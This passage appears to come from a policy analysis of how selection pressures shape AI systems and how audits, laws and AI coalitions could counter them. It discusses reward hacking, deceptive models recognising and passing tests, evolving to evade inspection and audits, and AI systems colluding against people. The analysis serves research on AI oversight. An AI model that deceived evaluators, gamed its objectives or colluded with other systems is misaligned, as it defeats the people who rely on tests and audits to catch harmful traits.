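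1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
3. It can produce variants, for example by rewriting itself, fine-tuning or merging.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as rewards, test scores, market success or avoiding detection.
5. It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or an organisation's procedures.

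The first four correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions, with copying listed separately. The fifth affects how easily a system could move from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A test of the model alone would miss these changes.

They would tie release to limits such as barring systems from buying cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and requiring them to run in isolation. Developers would also have to keep independent logs of risky tool use and test shutdown under unfamiliar conditions.

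These are mostly prohibitions and duties. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but don't specify how much persistence or variation is too much. Many ordinary assistants already have memories, compete for customers and use browsers, so a regulator that counted properties would flag a large part of the market. Checking whether the properties form a complete loop would be more useful. A system that changes itself but can't pass on the changes can't evolve, so reliably blocking inheritance would be enough to prevent evolution.

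Assessments also need repeating, because developers can add tools or memory after release. If a system were assessed only once, companies would have a reason to submit a simple version and add the risky parts later.

### Changing the criterion of success

The most direct approach is to reward different behaviour. Developers already do this through training objectives, but Hendrycks warns that agents exploit objectives that are badly chosen. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle past the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

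Hendrycks also proposes a "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates a debate among several moral theories before it acts. If people thought one theory 40% likely to be right and two others 30% likely each, the theories would get delegates in those proportions. This might prevent a system from pursuing one value to an extreme. But someone has to allocate the delegates, and a company could choose the allocation that customers liked best.

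Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want routine tests to put deceptive models at a disadvantage. Developers or regulators would have to run the tests often, and a deceptive model that recognised them could still pass. Hendrycks therefore suggests inspecting a model's internal workings, perhaps with other neural networks. But if developers keep only the models that pass inspection, selection will favour internals that look harmless to the inspector, whether or not they are.

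Harris would avoid human judges where possible. He suggests allocating computing power to programs according to how well they perform a well-defined computational task. A program would then gain nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. He concedes that it could still exploit flaws in the test.

Hendrycks's Volkswagen example shows how serious this objection is. The company installed software that changed how a car's engine ran during emissions tests. Instruments measured the exhaust, so there was no human judge to persuade, yet the company deceived the regulators who relied on the results. Harris's proposal may still help, because a general skill at manipulating people is probably more dangerous than a trick that fools one test. It is less useful for traits such as restraint, which nobody can measure well automatically.

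He also suggests limiting fitness, which a company could do by capping the computing power available to any one lineage. The cap would stop a new record-breaking system and its failed successors from taking over the population. But it would also limit the use of the best system, and a company could evade a cap imposed by outsiders by labelling one lineage as several.

### AI systems that police one another

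AI systems with good objectives can still produce bad results when they interact. Hendrycks therefore proposes that AI systems band together against any that try to dominate or exploit others. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and models it on human societies in which weaker members unite against a bully. If the coalition denied resources to aggressive systems, aggression would lower their fitness.

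Developers would have to build ways for different companies' systems to cooperate openly, and Hendrycks wants them to start early. The internet's designers paid little attention to security, and engineers have spent decades fixing the resulting problems.

The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against people. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on human wellbeing to function, but expects evolution to select against that dependence because systems could work more efficiently without it.

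Kim and colleagues found that current models share many errors, even across companies, so a coalition of them acting as police could also overlook the same fault in all its members. People would need to check the coalition's decisions independently, and policing would then lose some of the speed that made AI police attractive.

### Laws and promises in late 2026

Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where the US authority approves aircraft designs before they enter service. American rules don't yet require such approval for AI. Tam reports in *United States* that bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

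| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits start in 2028 | Safety practices that satisfy an auditor |
| California's auditor laws | Signed, with registration due to become compulsory in 2029 | Audits by qualified, independent firms |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 | Avoiding faults that could lead to fines or withdrawal |
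| Evaluators inside laboratories | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Conduct that withstands close observation |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Visible internal controls |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on laws in California and New York. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that it requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices.

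An audit of practices puts pressure on companies more than on particular models. A developer could follow its safety plan and still release a model that flatters users if the plan didn't cover flattery. Some models also leave the market within months, so one could be released and withdrawn between two annual audits.

Illinois will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The rule makes it harder to profit from hiding a known failure, but a company that looks less carefully for failures will have fewer to report. The law's protection for whistleblowers partly offsets that incentive, because employees can report what managers prefer to overlook.

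The law targets frontier AI businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Smaller developers avoid its costs, so a harmful trait could persist in their models even if it became rare in those of large companies.

Auditors are subject to selection too. If developers choose and pay them, lenient auditors may win more business, which would make audits less strict on average even if no auditor lowers its standards. California's new laws address this by barring auditors from work where a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity. Auditors also can't review their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. California doesn't require developers to get an audit, but having one can reduce their legal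 liability. Auditors must register starting in 2029, although Governor Gavin Newsom has brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

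For a large company, forced withdrawal from the European market is a more serious threat than a fine. If the Commission had a 60% chance of catching a violation and imposing the maximum 3% fine, the expected cost would be 1.8% of turnover. A trait that increased turnover by 5% would still be profitable. Losing the European market could cost far more, so the effect on selection depends on whether companies expect the Commission to order withdrawal.

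Evaluators inside laboratories could act earlier than any of these measures, because they might see a fault during training, before a company builds several products on the same model. But a company that admits them voluntarily can limit what they see. Newsom's order of 18 September raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies, which could make access depend less on the companies' goodwill.

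Under the White House accord, a committee of each company's board is also meant to oversee the internal and external reports, according to CBS News. The accord is nonbinding, so it affects selection mainly through reputation. A company might lose customers if it refused an audit that its rivals accepted, but the accord gives the company little reason to reject a profitable model whose fault the public can't see.

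### When an audit wins

Suppose a law required every new model to pass an audit that detected a harmful trait 60% of the time and blocked the release. Models without the trait always pass and leave one successor on average. Once released, a model with the trait leaves 1 + a successors, where a is its commercial advantage. With detection rate d, the audit makes the trait rarer if:

(1 − d) × (1 + a) < 1

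If an audit catches 60% of the models with a trait, the trait spreads only if its advantage exceeds 150%. With a 30% advantage, models with the trait leave 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 successors per model submitted. If 20% of models had the trait at first, about 11.5% would have it after one round and 3.4% after three.

The result changes if companies can resubmit a blocked model. Suppose each attempt has an independent 60% chance of detecting the trait.

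| Attempts allowed | Chance that a harmful model passes | Advantage the trait needs to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 150% |
| 2 | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |

With three attempts, a 30% advantage is enough for the trait to spread. A regulator could prevent this by making a failed audit count against later submissions of the same model, or by requiring evidence that the developer had removed the fault.

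Even with one attempt, an average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the audit catches the obvious form of the trait 85% of the time and the subtle form 10% of the time. If two thirds of harmful models have the obvious form, the audit catches 60% of harmful models overall. Both forms give a model a 30% commercial advantage, and each successor inherits its parent's form.

| Audit rounds | Harmless | Obvious form | Subtle form | Harmful models the next audit would catch |
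|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 4.6% | 13.7% | 29% |
| 2 | 82.9% | 0.9% | 16.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 10% |

The audit nearly eliminates the obvious form within three rounds, but the subtle form keeps spreading. Meanwhile, the share of submissions that the audit blocks falls from 18% to about 2%. A regulator who saw only this figure might conclude that the industry had become safer.

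To outweigh a 30% advantage, the audit must catch each form of the trait more than 23% of the time, so a high average catch rate across forms isn't enough. Harsher penalties may not help, since Lo and Zhao found that they can favour evasion when evaluation is imperfect.

A second audit with different blind spots could stop the subtle models from spreading. If it independently caught 20% of them, the two audits together would catch 28%. Each subtle model would then leave an average of 0.72 × 1.3, or about 0.94, successors, so their number would slowly fall. Hendrycks recommends combining imperfect safeguards for this reason. A second audit that used the same tests as the first would add much less.

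Developers can also create the subtle form themselves if they retrain a blocked model until it passes, because they may teach it to avoid detection instead of removing the fault. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and changing them between rounds. They would also need to examine released models for faults the audit missed, because the number of blocked models could fall either because the trait has disappeared or because it has become harder to detect.
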